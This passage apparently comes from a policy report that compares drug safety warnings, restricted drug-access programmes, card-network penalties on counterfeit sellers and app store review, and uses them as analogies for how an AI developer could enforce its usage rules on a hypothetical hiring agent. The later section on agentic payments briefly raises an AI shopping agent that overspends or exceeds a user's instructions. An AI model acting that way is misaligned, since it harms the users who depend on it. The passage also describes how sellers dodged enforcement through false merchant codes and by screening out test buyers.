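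Dusetzina also found that warnings affected new patients more than existing ones. Use of a drug fell faster when doctors had an alternative, and warnings worked better when they were repeated or specific. Most doctors and patients did not know the specific recommendations, but many doctors still prescribed less, perhaps because they had heard only that the drug was dangerous.

In March 2020, the FDA announced a boxed warning about depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts for montelukast, an asthma drug. Prescribing then changed more for new patients than for existing ones. In *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026) followed the insurance claims of about 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients a month from 2017 to 2022. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far later figures depart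 from it. Before the warning, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who were not on montelukast started it each month. That rate immediately fell by 1.7 per 1,000, or nearly 30%, and stayed down. Total use fell by only about 5% over two years, because most existing patients kept taking the drug.

Those patients may have had good reasons to take montelukast. Someone who has taken it for years without trouble has some evidence that it suits her, and doctors often prescribe it after other treatments have failed. Shanmugam and colleagues also note that some patients and doctors may not have known about the warning. The pandemic began in the same month, which could have distorted the results, but use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising.

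The same researchers list earlier warnings that had mixed effects on prescribing. Prescriptions for metoclopramide, a stomach drug, fell substantially after a boxed warning, but a boxed warning for the antidepressant bupropion had no measurable effect. Doctors prescribed fewer fluoroquinolone antibiotics after warnings about nerve damage, but not after a later warning about tears in the aorta, the body's main artery.

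### A letter and a bulletin in Scotland

The British drug regulator issued two warnings, five years apart, that provide a rough test of whether wording matters. Doctors often give antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia to calm them, although the drugs raise the risk of stroke and death. In March 2004, the regulator sent every prescriber a letter marked urgent. It advised against using risperidone and olanzapine for the behavioural symptoms of dementia, and told doctors to review every dementia patient already on a drug of that type. In March 2009, the regulator extended the warning to all antipsychotics, but mainly through a bulletin with a limited circulation. The bulletin asked doctors to weigh the risks carefully but did not tell them to review patients already on the drugs.

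In *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013) used the records of 87 Scottish general practices from 2001 to 2011 to study the effects of two warnings, a letter and a later bulletin. Before the letter, the share of dementia patients on an antipsychotic was rising by about 0.6 percentage points a quarter. It fell by 5.9 points immediately after the letter, then stayed roughly level. The bulletin had no immediate effect, but the share then declined slowly, from 18.4% in early 2009 to 13.5% two years later. Doctors were starting fewer patients on the drugs but were no more likely than before to take existing patients off them.

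This supports the idea that a warning works better when it gives people a definite task, but cannot prove it, because the letter also reached more doctors and was marked urgent, and other official guidance on dementia came out around the time of the bulletin. Guthrie and colleagues also found that use of the two named drugs fell quickly after the letter, but doctors partly replaced them with other antipsychotics, at first mostly haloperidol, whose risks the regulator had not yet established.

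### Warnings that overshot

In February 2008, the FDA issued a public health advisory about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour among users. Within a year, use in the health system for US veterans fell by 68.7%, from 32,581 patients a quarter to 10,182, as Desai, Good and colleagues found in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (2019). Medicaid prescriptions fell by 38.0%. Most of the fall had already happened when the FDA added a boxed warning in July 2009.

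A large trial in 2016 then found no significant increase in psychiatric harm compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December. Desai and colleagues estimate that the drop in use among veterans left about 20,500 more people smoking and may have led to 454 deaths. Both figures assume that use would otherwise have stayed at its 2008 level and that varenicline patients would have quit at the rate seen in another study. The researchers describe the number of deaths as uncertain.

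Use of the drug fell much further in the veterans' health system than in the other system, even though doctors in both received the same FDA advisory. The veterans' system, under unusual pressure after newspaper reports and a hearing in Congress, also issued its own warnings and required a suicide-risk assessment before anyone started the drug. The researchers think these extra measures probably explain the difference, though they could not separate the effects of the system's own rules from those of the FDA's warnings. If they are right, an organisation that employs doctors can make an outside warning much more effective. The supermarket chain could do the same for Anthropic's rule on human review by telling its recruiters how to carry it out and checking that they do.

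Antidepressants for young people are the most disputed case. The FDA based its warning on 24 short placebo-controlled trials with about 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, and no participants died by suicide. The FDA issued an advisory in 2003, added a boxed warning soon afterwards and extended it to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to keep prescribing the drugs where needed and to watch patients more closely.

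Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, looked for every study of what happened after the warning. They found 34, 11 of which had designs strong enough to limit bias. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors monitored patients for suicidal thoughts more often, and it found no sign that they did. Several found that visits, diagnoses and treatment for depression fell among young people. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide then rose markedly, and the researchers want the FDA to reconsider the warning.

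The fall in care is better established than the rise in suicidal behaviour. Soumerai and colleagues use poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for suicide attempts. Catherine Barber and two other injury researchers criticised this proxy in the *BMJ* in 2014, after Soumerai and others used it in an earlier study. They argued that it misses most suicide attempts and includes many poisonings that were not attempts, and that other national data showed no rise in attempts among the young. Data on suicide deaths avoid this problem, but many other things influence suicide, so a rise after a warning does not show that the warning caused it. The criticism of the proxy does not affect the finding on monitoring, although that finding comes from a single study.

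### Fast-acting fentanyl: a warning with a gate

Since 2007, the FDA has been able to require a drug's maker to run a safety programme, under a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), in addition to labelling the drug. The strictest programmes allow only enrolled doctors to prescribe the drug and only enrolled pharmacies to dispense it. Unlike a label, this lets the maker withhold access from those who don't enrol. AI developers' verified access programmes have a similar design.

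The programme for fast-acting fentanyl is a good test because researchers have obtained so much of its paperwork. The drug comes as lozenges, tablets and sprays that treat sudden surges of pain in cancer patients, and it is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. Patients must already be opioid-tolerant, because any dose can stop the breathing of someone who isn't. Opioid-tolerant patients are those who have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer.

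The FDA had tried milder measures first. It approved the first of these products for home use in 1998, with strong labelling and education for doctors, and a second in 2006 with a similar plan. By 2008, it had reports of deaths among people whose doctors had prescribed the drug for migraine or back pain. The stricter programme began in March 2012. According to a briefing document by the FDA (2018), it worked like this:

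1. The doctor completes training on the risks and enrols. She has to renew this every two years.
2. Pharmacies train and enrol too, and wholesalers may supply only enrolled pharmacies.
3. The doctor and patient sign an agreement that they understand the risks. The doctor sends it in within ten working days of the first prescription, and the patient can fill at most three prescriptions before it arrives.
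4. The pharmacist enters each prescription into the computer network that normally handles insurance claims. The network checks the enrolments and the paperwork, and refuses authorisation if anything is missing.
5. The makers survey doctors, pharmacists and patients, and report the results to the FDA every year.

This mostly worked as an administrative system. In the year to October 2017, the programme eventually authorised 92.4% of prescriptions. When it never authorised one, the usual reason was an incomplete agreement or a doctor who had not enrolled. The exceptions were mostly in closed health systems, which run their own pharmacies and had to request authorisation by telephone or fax. Two of these dispensed more than half of their fentanyl prescriptions without requesting it. But the network checked only that the right people had signed the right forms, not whether the patient was opioid-tolerant.

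#### Doctors who passed the test

Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain 4,877 pages of reports and letters about the programme. Among doctors surveyed after one year, 87.4% correctly answered that patients without opioid tolerance must not take the drug, and after five years 91.8% did. Both figures were above the 65% that the makers and the FDA had agreed to count as adequate. The surveys probably overstate how many doctors knew the rule, since only about 6% of those invited took part, each for a payment of $125.

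After four years, by contrast, the insurance and pharmacy records showed no sign of opioid tolerance in 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) when they received the drug. (The share was up to 42% for 2012 to 2015 in the FDA document.) After five years, the makers calculated the share separately for each product, and it ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%.

Doctors also commonly prescribed the drug outside cancer, and were quite open about doing so. In the four-year survey, 34.2% said they prescribed it for long-term pain not caused by cancer. Asked why, about a third of these said it was effective, a third that it worked fast, and somewhat fewer that other medicines had failed. Some doctors had misunderstood the label, but many disagreed with it, and more training would do little to change their minds. In 2019 Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, described "a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and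 prescriber behavior".

The makers' plan for such cases listed prescribing to a patient without opioid tolerance as a violation, and allowed them to warn, suspend or remove the doctor. Rollman and colleagues found no report that the makers had removed any doctor for inappropriate prescribing in the first five years. The makers had not reported any instances of such prescribing, although their own figures suggested there were thousands. They looked for violations in call-centre reports, the enrolment database and what others told them, none of which would normally reveal a patient's earlier prescriptions. The cases they did pursue concerned paperwork. In the sixth year, they identified 28 doctors who each had at least five patients without a signed agreement.

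The threat of removal deters violations only if the chance of being caught (p) times the loss from removal (L) exceeds the gain from breaking the rules (g). Removal would have been some loss to a pain specialist who relied on these drugs, but the chance of being caught was close to zero. The makers also earned money from every prescription, so they had little reason to look harder for violations.

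The FDA also weakened the rule. At first, doctors had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". Some complained that this restricted their medical judgment, and in November 2013 the FDA let them sign a statement that they understood what opioid tolerance means instead. A doctor could then sign truthfully and still prescribe the drug to a patient who wasn't opioid tolerant, whom it might kill. The equivalent change to Pellworth's screen would be to have recruiters confirm that they know what reading a CV involves, rather than that they have read the applicant's CV.

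For years, the FDA responded to bad results mainly by asking for better data. In August 2014, it told the makers to track doctors who prescribed to patients without tolerance. A year later, it asked for an analysis of insurance claims, and in December 2017 it concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal. The FDA could fine the makers or declare a drug misbranded, but the HHS Office of Inspector General thought these measures were impractical for simple violations and could endanger patients who needed the drugs. By September 2019, the FDA had not found the makers in violation of the programme.

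#### The case that it helped

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) reports more favourable results. It analysed 2010 to 2014 claims from Medicare's drug plans, which cover older and disabled people. Prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl fell immediately by 26.7% when the programme began, while opioid prescriptions as a whole did not change. Before the programme, an average of 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth as soon as the programme began, then kept falling by about 2% a month.

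The two sets of results are compatible, because the share of patients lacking tolerance can fall by a fifth and still be far too high. Rollman and colleagues report how many patients lacked tolerance years after the programme began, with no figure from before it for comparison. Fleischman and colleagues measured the change.

They also defined tolerance differently. The makers required at least seven continuous days of sufficient opioids immediately before the fentanyl prescription. Fleischman and colleagues averaged each patient's doses over the previous 7, 14, 30, 60 and 90 days, and counted the patient as tolerant if any average was high enough. A patient who collected a 20-day supply of morphine at 120 mg a day four weeks ago, and has taken nothing since it ran out, has a 30-day average of 80 mg. Fleischman and colleagues would call her tolerant, but the makers would not. The looser definition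 therefore gives lower figures for non-tolerant patients throughout.

Nobody measured what share of patients lacked tolerance by the makers' definition before the programme. If it was 60%, for example, a fall of the size that Fleischman and colleagues found at the start would have brought it to about 46%, which is inside the range that Rollman and colleagues report. The two studies covered different patients and partly different years, so their percentages would not match exactly in any case.

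Even in the Medicare data, total prescribing began to climb again after about a year and returned to nearly its old level, although fewer doctors were prescribing the drug. The rise coincided with the success of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose maker, Insys, helped doctors and patients meet the programme's requirements. In 2019, a jury found Insys executives guilty of bribing medical practitioners to prescribe Subsys off-label. The safety programme, which the makers ran, was therefore competing with one maker's sales campaign.

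The programme's paperwork also reduced suitable prescriptions about as much as unsuitable ones. In the main analysis, prescriptions fell by about 27% both for patients with cancer, for whom the drug was meant, and for patients without it.

The FDA eventually changed the programme so that, from March 2021, the doctor had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription and the pharmacy had to verify it before dispensing. This could have shown whether a required check works better when it tests for the dangerous condition itself, but little time and few patients remained for study. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers*, the makers chose to end production in September 2024, when fewer than 150 people were still taking the drugs.

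#### A voluntary version

For long-acting opioids, which far more people take, the FDA chose a less strict programme in 2012. The makers had to fund training for doctors, but no doctor had to take it. The makers were supposed to have trained 80,000 prescribers by the third yearly report, but had trained 37,512. Two years later, they had trained 88,316 against a target of 192,000. Opioid prescribing and its harms were falling, but they had been falling before the programme began, and the FDA could not tell whether the programme had contributed.

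In 2018, the FDA replaced the goal of reducing harm with that of educating health professionals, which is easier to measure. Its advisers had mostly favoured compulsory training, but the FDA kept it voluntary because a compulsory scheme on that scale might make it harder for patients to get pain relief.

### Clozapine: when the gate does harm

Clozapine is often the best drug for schizophrenia when other drugs have not helped. In rare cases, it destroys so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection can kill, so patients need regular blood tests. For decades, US pharmacies could not dispense it without evidence of a recent test, a rule known as "no blood, no drug". Unlike the fentanyl network, this rule required a test for the dangerous condition itself.

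The clozapine programme was also strict enough to hurt patients who were in no danger from the drug. If a laboratory sent a result late or the computer system failed, a patient could miss doses, and stopping clozapine suddenly can bring psychosis back. When a revised programme started in November 2021, doctors and pharmacists met such long delays that the FDA suspended parts of it within days. Many psychiatrists avoided prescribing clozapine, and critics partly blamed the paperwork.

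In November 2024, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary for safe use. The FDA stopped expecting doctors and pharmacies to take part in February 2025 and formally ended the programme that June. The label still carries the boxed warning and the advice to test patients' blood. By then psychiatrists had more than thirty years of experience with the tests, and the FDA judged that they would keep testing even if pharmacists no longer withheld the drug from untested patients. Testing rates after the programme's end will help show how far a professional habit lasts without enforcement.

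### What a warning can ask for

Written warnings had the most effect when a doctor could comply through a single choice, made when starting a new patient on treatment, and had another drug to offer. They had little effect when complying meant extra work for every patient every month. Some rules in AI usage policies are similarly easy to follow. Pellworth, for example, can obey Anthropic's ban on inferring emotions by leaving out one feature. The rule that a qualified person must meaningfully review each applicant is much closer to asking doctors to monitor patients. Judging by the drug evidence, most recruiters would not keep doing such reviews for long if a written rule were their only reason to.

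Restricting access to a drug can help, but the fentanyl makers enforced the signing of forms rather than safe prescribing. The clozapine programme made access depend on the safety check itself, but the FDA eventually judged the burden too great. Warnings can also do harm by discouraging appropriate use, as they probably did with varenicline. If AI suppliers described hiring as a high-risk use without telling builders what to do about it, the most careful builders might be the first to leave the market.

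## Does the threat of losing payment access change what merchants do?

The banks that give merchants access to Visa and Mastercard earn money from every sale, as the fentanyl makers did from every prescription. But unlike the drug makers, the banks can lose much of that money when a merchant breaks the rules.

### How a network's rule reaches a merchant

Visa and Mastercard usually have no contract with the merchants that take their cards. When a shopper enters her card number on a website, the merchant passes it to its bank, the acquirer, which asks the shopper's bank, the issuer, to approve the payment. The network carries the request between the two banks and has contracts with both. Visa says its published rules govern its financial-institution clients, and it refers merchants to their agreements with their acquirers.

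A network therefore punishes the acquirer for what the merchant does. Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about cybercrime, described how this worked for counterfeit goods:

1. A brand owner buys the goods as a test and complains to the network.
2. The network warns the merchant's acquirer that it may have to pay a fine.
3. The acquirer investigates, and can contest the complaint if it thinks the brand owner is wrong.
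4. If it does not contest the complaint, it must prevent further sales of that kind or pay a rising series of fines.

As McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012), the network can ultimately stop a bank from opening merchant accounts at all.

The acquirer also carries the risk of disputed payments. A shopper can contest a payment many months after making it, and if she wins, the issuer takes the money back from the acquirer, which is called a chargeback. The acquirer normally recovers the money from the merchant, but it bears the loss if the merchant has vanished.

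Acquirers protect themselves by demanding security in advance. They commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days from merchants they consider high-risk, and can use that money to cover fines and refunds. If someone alleges a crime, the merchant may never get the money back. High-risk merchants may also pay 10% or more of each sale in fees, while an ordinary shop may pay less than 2%. Many banks refuse such merchants. In June 2011, Visa officially classed online pharmacies as high-risk, alongside gambling, and required any acquirer that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital.

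The networks also make it harder for a merchant to start again at another bank. Mastercard runs MATCH, a shared list of terminated merchants. An acquirer that closes an account for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks must add the merchant to the list, where it stays for five years. Other acquirers must check the list before signing up a new merchant. They may still accept a listed merchant, but few want to.

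An AI developer could copy part of this system by charging a cloud provider for violations by the builders that provider serves. The cloud provider would then have a reason to ask Pellworth for a deposit and to look at its review screen before accepting it as a customer.

### Two years of test purchases

McCoy and colleagues studied businesses that sold counterfeit medicines and software, mostly through spam. In this trade, the sponsor of an "affiliate programme" supplies the goods, website designs and card processing, and pays freelance advertisers a commission of about 40% on each sale they bring in. The researchers followed 40 programmes for two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. They tried to place 676 orders with Visa cards, and 429 went through. The card-issuing banks then told them which acquirer and merchant account had received each payment.

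The orders led to only 30 acquirers, five of which appeared just once or twice. In an earlier study, the same group found that three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in more than 95% of the spam it examined. A seller who lost one bank therefore had few others to try.

In November 2011, brand owners began sending a wave of complaints to the networks. McCoy and colleagues learned the dates of about 170 complaints against accounts belonging to more than 25 programmes. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared from the researchers' data within 30 days.

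To see whether this hurt the programmes, the researchers checked what happened when they next ordered from a programme whose account had stopped working. They compared 48 such accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not, and that had perhaps closed because the bank had become nervous or too many customers had asked for refunds. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a complaint beyond that of an ordinary closure.

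After a complaint, 69% of the next purchases went through a different bank, compared with 45% when there had been no complaint. But 21% of programmes' accounts had no successful purchase after a complaint, only slightly more than the 18% without one. On average, complaints led more sellers to change banks but put few more out of business. The results differed greatly between the two trades.

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
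|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Most pharmacies that drew a complaint moved to another bank, and they failed slightly less often than pharmacies that had lost an account for other reasons. One programme, PharmCash, had an account in Mauritius and another in Georgia when complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. Both accounts were gone within two months, and PharmCash opened a new one at each bank. When more complaints led to those being closed, it moved to two banks in China.

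The software sellers failed about twice as often after a complaint as without one, but the rate after a complaint is based on only 16 accounts, six of which failed. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. Some programmes had several accounts in the data, so the 16 cases are not fully independent. An order could also fail because the seller had recognised a test buyer, even though its bank account still worked.

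The sellers provide better evidence that the software trade collapsed. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, another post said that all the software programmes had closed, though a few had survived. Many of the researchers' orders were failing at the same time.

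McCoy and colleagues attribute the collapse to one software company, which complained about every programme and then about every new account a programme opened. Even a bank that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to accept a customer whose account was sure to bring a complaint within weeks. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security that the company had acted very quickly and not limited itself to its own products. No drug maker had yet been as thorough. The pharmacies were also more numerous, profitable and sophisticated, so the same campaign might have worked less well on them.

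Four banks had handled nearly all the software sellers' payments, and one of these, Latvijas Krajbanka, ran into a banking crisis in the same month that the complaints began. Some sellers would have needed a new bank even without the complaints, but the crisis does not explain why they struggled so much to find one.

### What a closed account costs

The deterrence condition, p × L > g, helps explain why the software company had to be so persistent. Suppose a pharmacy sells $1 million of counterfeit pills a month. Savage put such programmes' net revenue at 10% to 20% of sales, so at 15% the pharmacy's gain from one more month of selling, g, is $150,000.

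Before brand owners turned to the banks, they often had the website's domain name suspended. A seller can replace a domain within minutes for a few dollars, according to McCoy and colleagues. If L is $10, suspension will not deter the pharmacy even if it happens every month.

Replacing a bank takes weeks and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost revenue. If the pharmacy's acquirer holds back 10% of sales for 180 days, it will be holding about $600,000 after six months. Three weeks without card payments would cost roughly another $100,000 in profit. L is then about $700,000, and the pharmacy should stop if its chance of losing the account in the coming month is above 21%.

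If the pharmacy loses that account and opens another, the new bank will have held back only $100,000 after one month, so L is about $200,000 and p must exceed 75% to deter the pharmacy. The pharmacy loses the most in the first closure because the first bank has had time to collect a large deposit. To deter someone who keeps opening new accounts, the enforcer has to find nearly all of them quickly, as the software company did.

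Fines make the threat more serious. In June 2012, the manager of a pharmacy programme wrote on a Russian forum that Visa had begun imposing fines of $25,000 for every domain that offered brands such as Viagra, and that every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. The banks could usually recover the money from merchants with enough turnover, but they still faced audits and reputational damage, and some had stopped serving pharmacies. The manager had reason to blame Visa for his programme's troubles, but McCoy and colleagues saw the same shortage of willing banks in forums where brokers sold merchant accounts.

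In the earlier example, losing its model would cost Pellworth $20,000. That is far more than losing a domain name would cost and far less than losing an established merchant account, though the cost of replacing an API account varies widely between builders.

### Ways around the rules

Sellers also responded to the card networks' system by disguising what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the merchant's line of business. When the study began in 2010, close to 90% of the drug sales carried a correct code. Visa then singled out the pharmacy codes as high-risk, and sellers began to present themselves as grocers or cosmetics shops. Almost half the drug sales carried a false code over the last eight months of the study, and about 70% did in the last two. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency.

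Merchants who disguise their sales with false coding risk losing their accounts for that alone. A payment network ordinarily acts against counterfeit goods only after the brand owner complains, but false coding breaks its rules regardless of what the merchant sells. Many banks close a disguised account as soon as they learn about it.

Other sellers kept their accounts by changing what they sold. Two software programmes removed the complaining company's products and went on selling counterfeits of other brands. Their banks kept serving them because the company could no longer complain and nobody else did. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with "sildenafil citrate", the same drug without the trademark. This might satisfy the brand owner, but it would not protect customers from contaminated pills. Similarly, the makers in the fentanyl programme had enforced the part of the rule that was easiest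 to check.

Sellers also tried to keep out the test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned customers to confirm their orders, and some demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. Others blocked cards from particular banks, so the researchers had to find new card issuers. One programme stopped offering Visa to customers in the United States but still accepted it from European internet addresses.

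These precautions drove away real customers, so evasion reduced sales even when it succeeded. After a programme called RxPayouts began asking for photo identification, one of its advertisers complained that only about 10% of his orders still went through. Some programmes served only existing customers, although repeat orders had made up just 30% of sales at a pharmacy the group had studied earlier.

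The sellers could not easily do without cards either. They tried Western Union, bank transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. Savage wrote in the comments under the Krebs article that sales fell to about a tenth when a programme lost Visa and Mastercard, because American shoppers did not want to pay in unfamiliar ways. He said the exceptions were people who badly wanted something, such as gamblers and buyers of oxycodone.

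Test purchases work well against counterfeit pills because the sale itself is the violation. Anthropic could test Pellworth similarly by submitting a made-up application at three in the morning. A rejection four seconds later would be good evidence that no qualified person had reviewed it. But Pellworth could defeat the test without losing sales by holding every rejection until office hours.

### Pornhub: removing access to a large company

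Pornhub, one of the world's most visited websites, could not change its name and start again as the spam programmes could. On 4 December 2020, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof reported that it hosted videos of rape and child sexual abuse. Four days later, Pornhub stopped accepting uploads from unverified users but left their existing videos online. Visa and Mastercard cut off card payments to the site on 10 December, and on 14 December Pornhub suspended every video whose uploader it had not verified. The technology site Motherboard reported that the number of videos shown in Pornhub's search bar fell from about 13.5 million to fewer than 5 million.

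The timing suggests that the networks' withdrawal pushed Pornhub to go further than it had planned. It does not prove this, because Pornhub was also facing lawsuits, angry legislators and reporters around the world. The number of suspended videos also does not measure how much unlawful material Pornhub removed, since it includes lawful videos by people who had never verified their accounts.

Pornhub complied but did not get its card payments back. It could carry on without them because it also earned money from advertising. The performers who sold their own videos there had fewer other sources of income, and most of them had verified their accounts and broken no rule. Critics have since made a similar complaint about payment pressure on lawful video games.

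In 2021, Mastercard began requiring the banks that process payments for adult sites to certify that each site checked the age and identity of everyone who uploaded or appeared in a video, obtained their consent, and reviewed videos before publication. The rule gave sites a way to keep their payment access, which a permanent ban does not. It also required banks to certify work that they would mostly not see.

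### Chip terminals: charging for the harm

The card networks got most American shops to install chip terminals without threatening to expel them. Magnetic stripes were easy to copy onto counterfeit cards. A chip is much harder to copy, but it protects against counterfeiting only if the shop's terminal can read it. Before October 2015, the issuer usually bore the loss from a counterfeit card used in a US shop. From then on, if the genuine card had a chip and the shop had not installed a chip terminal, the acquirer bore the loss and normally passed it on to the shop.

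The network does not have to catch anyone under this rule, because the payment record shows how the terminal read the card. A shop can also estimate what it stands to lose, and one that expects $3,000 a year in counterfeit fraud has a good reason to buy a $500 terminal.

By Visa's count, US locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.1 million in December 2018. At merchants that had upgraded, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 76%. Banks were issuing chip cards during the same years, and the terminals would have been useless without them, so the rule was not the only cause. About a third of US storefronts had not upgraded after three years. Petrol stations, where new equipment is expensive, got extra time until 2021.

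Some of the fraud moved online, where a chip offers no protection. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was also growing, so only part of the increase came from criminals switching methods.

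An AI developer could use the same approach for a safeguard it can verify automatically, for example by charging more for requests from agents that lack a required filter. This would be much harder with the review of job applicants, because a bad review doesn't leave as clear a record as a swiped card does.

### When an AI agent does the buying

The card networks now have to decide how their rules apply to AI agents. In October 2025, Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants tell genuine agents from malicious bots. Visa published a framework for agents' purchases on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026).

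The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that offers the shopping agent to the cardholder, whether or not it made the underlying model. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the provider must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, keep the agent's spending within them and preserve records. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), by Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, gives the fullest account of the current rules, which date from 24 October 2026. The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and check her identity before the agent may store a card or act on an instruction. Each instruction needs an expiry date, and the order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. Visa may disqualify a provider.

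Builders depend only partly on the provider's honesty here, because the payment network also provides a technical safeguard, like the review setting on Bedrock. The agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that the network can restrict, and Visa checks that each payment request matches the instructions the user authenticated. If a user allows up to $300 for a flight, the network can refuse a $900 payment before any money moves.

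Mastercard has relied more on products than on published rules. It launched Agent Pay in 2025, and its *Agentic commerce standards* describes tokens that tie an agent to one user. When the law firm FBT Gibbons examined Mastercard's public processing rules in 2026 for *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, the rules did not mention agents. Mastercard has since published principles calling for clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but Chargeflow notes that they do not settle who is liable.

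#### Who pays for a bad purchase

The easiest case is ordinary fraud. Suresh, who leads work on agent purchases at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that if a criminal misuses a properly authenticated agent with a valid token, the issuer generally bears the loss, as it would for other token payments.

Deciding who should pay is harder when the agent follows its instructions badly. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, told *Fortune* that a network needs to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. But as Umoh points out in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, an agent could stay within its budget and still book a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. Goodwin's example is a connecting flight that meets all the user's conditions but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags.

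Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for anything the agent provider does, but Visa added no new dispute procedure, and the existing ones still apply. US law lets a consumer dispute a credit card charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some people to use this right merely because they dislike what their agent chose, and expects merchants to bear the loss in practice. To contest a dispute, a merchant has to prove that the cardholder authorised the purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) asks how a merchant could prove this when the cardholder never made the payment herself.

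The consumer is worse off with a debit card. Someone who gives another person her card or code is generally responsible for what that person spends, even beyond the agreed limit, until she tells her bank to stop it. Goodwin considers it largely settled that this rule also covers AI agents, but Chargeflow considers it an open question because US regulators have not yet applied the rule to software.

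The company that built the agent does not automatically bear the loss in either case. A user can sue the company if the agent exceeds her instructions. A large merchant can make the company accept the risk by contract, but a small shop probably cannot. American Express has promised to protect its cardholders when a registered agent makes a purchase, though Suresh notes that this does not settle what the merchant loses. A New York enforcement attorney argued in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

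The attorney's proposal is closer to how the networks dealt with chip terminals, which made the shop bear the loss when it could have prevented it by installing better equipment. A merchant that sells an unsuitable flight can do little about the agent that chose it, but the agent's builder could have added a warning about short connections. If the merchant keeps paying for such losses, the builder's main reason to add one will be the risk of losing customers or, in a serious case, its registration with Visa.

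#### Banks that refuse and payments that avoid the card networks

Some issuers are acting before the rules improve. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card numbers its customers have given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The payment company Stripe gets agents' purchases through by using one-time virtual cards instead. Merchants complain that these cost them more because the networks class them as commercial cards.

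An agent can also avoid cards entirely. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. The payment settles at once, and the buyer has no right to reverse it. None of the card networks' rules apply, so a provider that Visa had disqualified could keep operating through x402 wherever merchants accepted it. The counterfeit pharmacies failed to switch away from cards because their customers disliked unfamiliar ways of paying. That reluctance may protect the card networks less when an agent pays, since the shopper might never notice which method it used.

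## Does review before release keep harmful products out? App stores and OpenAI's former app review

An app store can examine a product before release, whereas a card network usually learns what a merchant sells only after sales begin. If this kind of review works, Anthropic could inspect Pellworth's review screen before the agent handles its first applicant.

### What an app store controls

Review starts when a developer submits a finished app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require a demo account, working back-end services and an explanation of any non-obvious feature. Apple says that experts review every app and that it scans each one for malware. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, also uses human reviewers, and rechecks apps after publication.

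The phone's operating system also limits what an app can do, even if the reviewer missed something. An app cannot read the user's location or contacts unless the system allows it, which normally requires the user's permission. Apple reserves some technical features for apps that it has granted an "entitlement", a permission for a limited use.

After release, Apple or Google can remove an app or close its maker's account. A new account costs $99 a year at Apple and $25 once at Google, so someone who makes throwaway apps loses little when an account is closed. But a company that reaches its customers through an iPhone app may lose most of its business, because Apple allows rival app marketplaces only in a few places, such as the European Union and Japan. Android users can more easily install apps from outside Google's store.

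Removing an app from a store does not necessarily help people who already have it. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found that apps the two stores had removed still worked on testers' phones.

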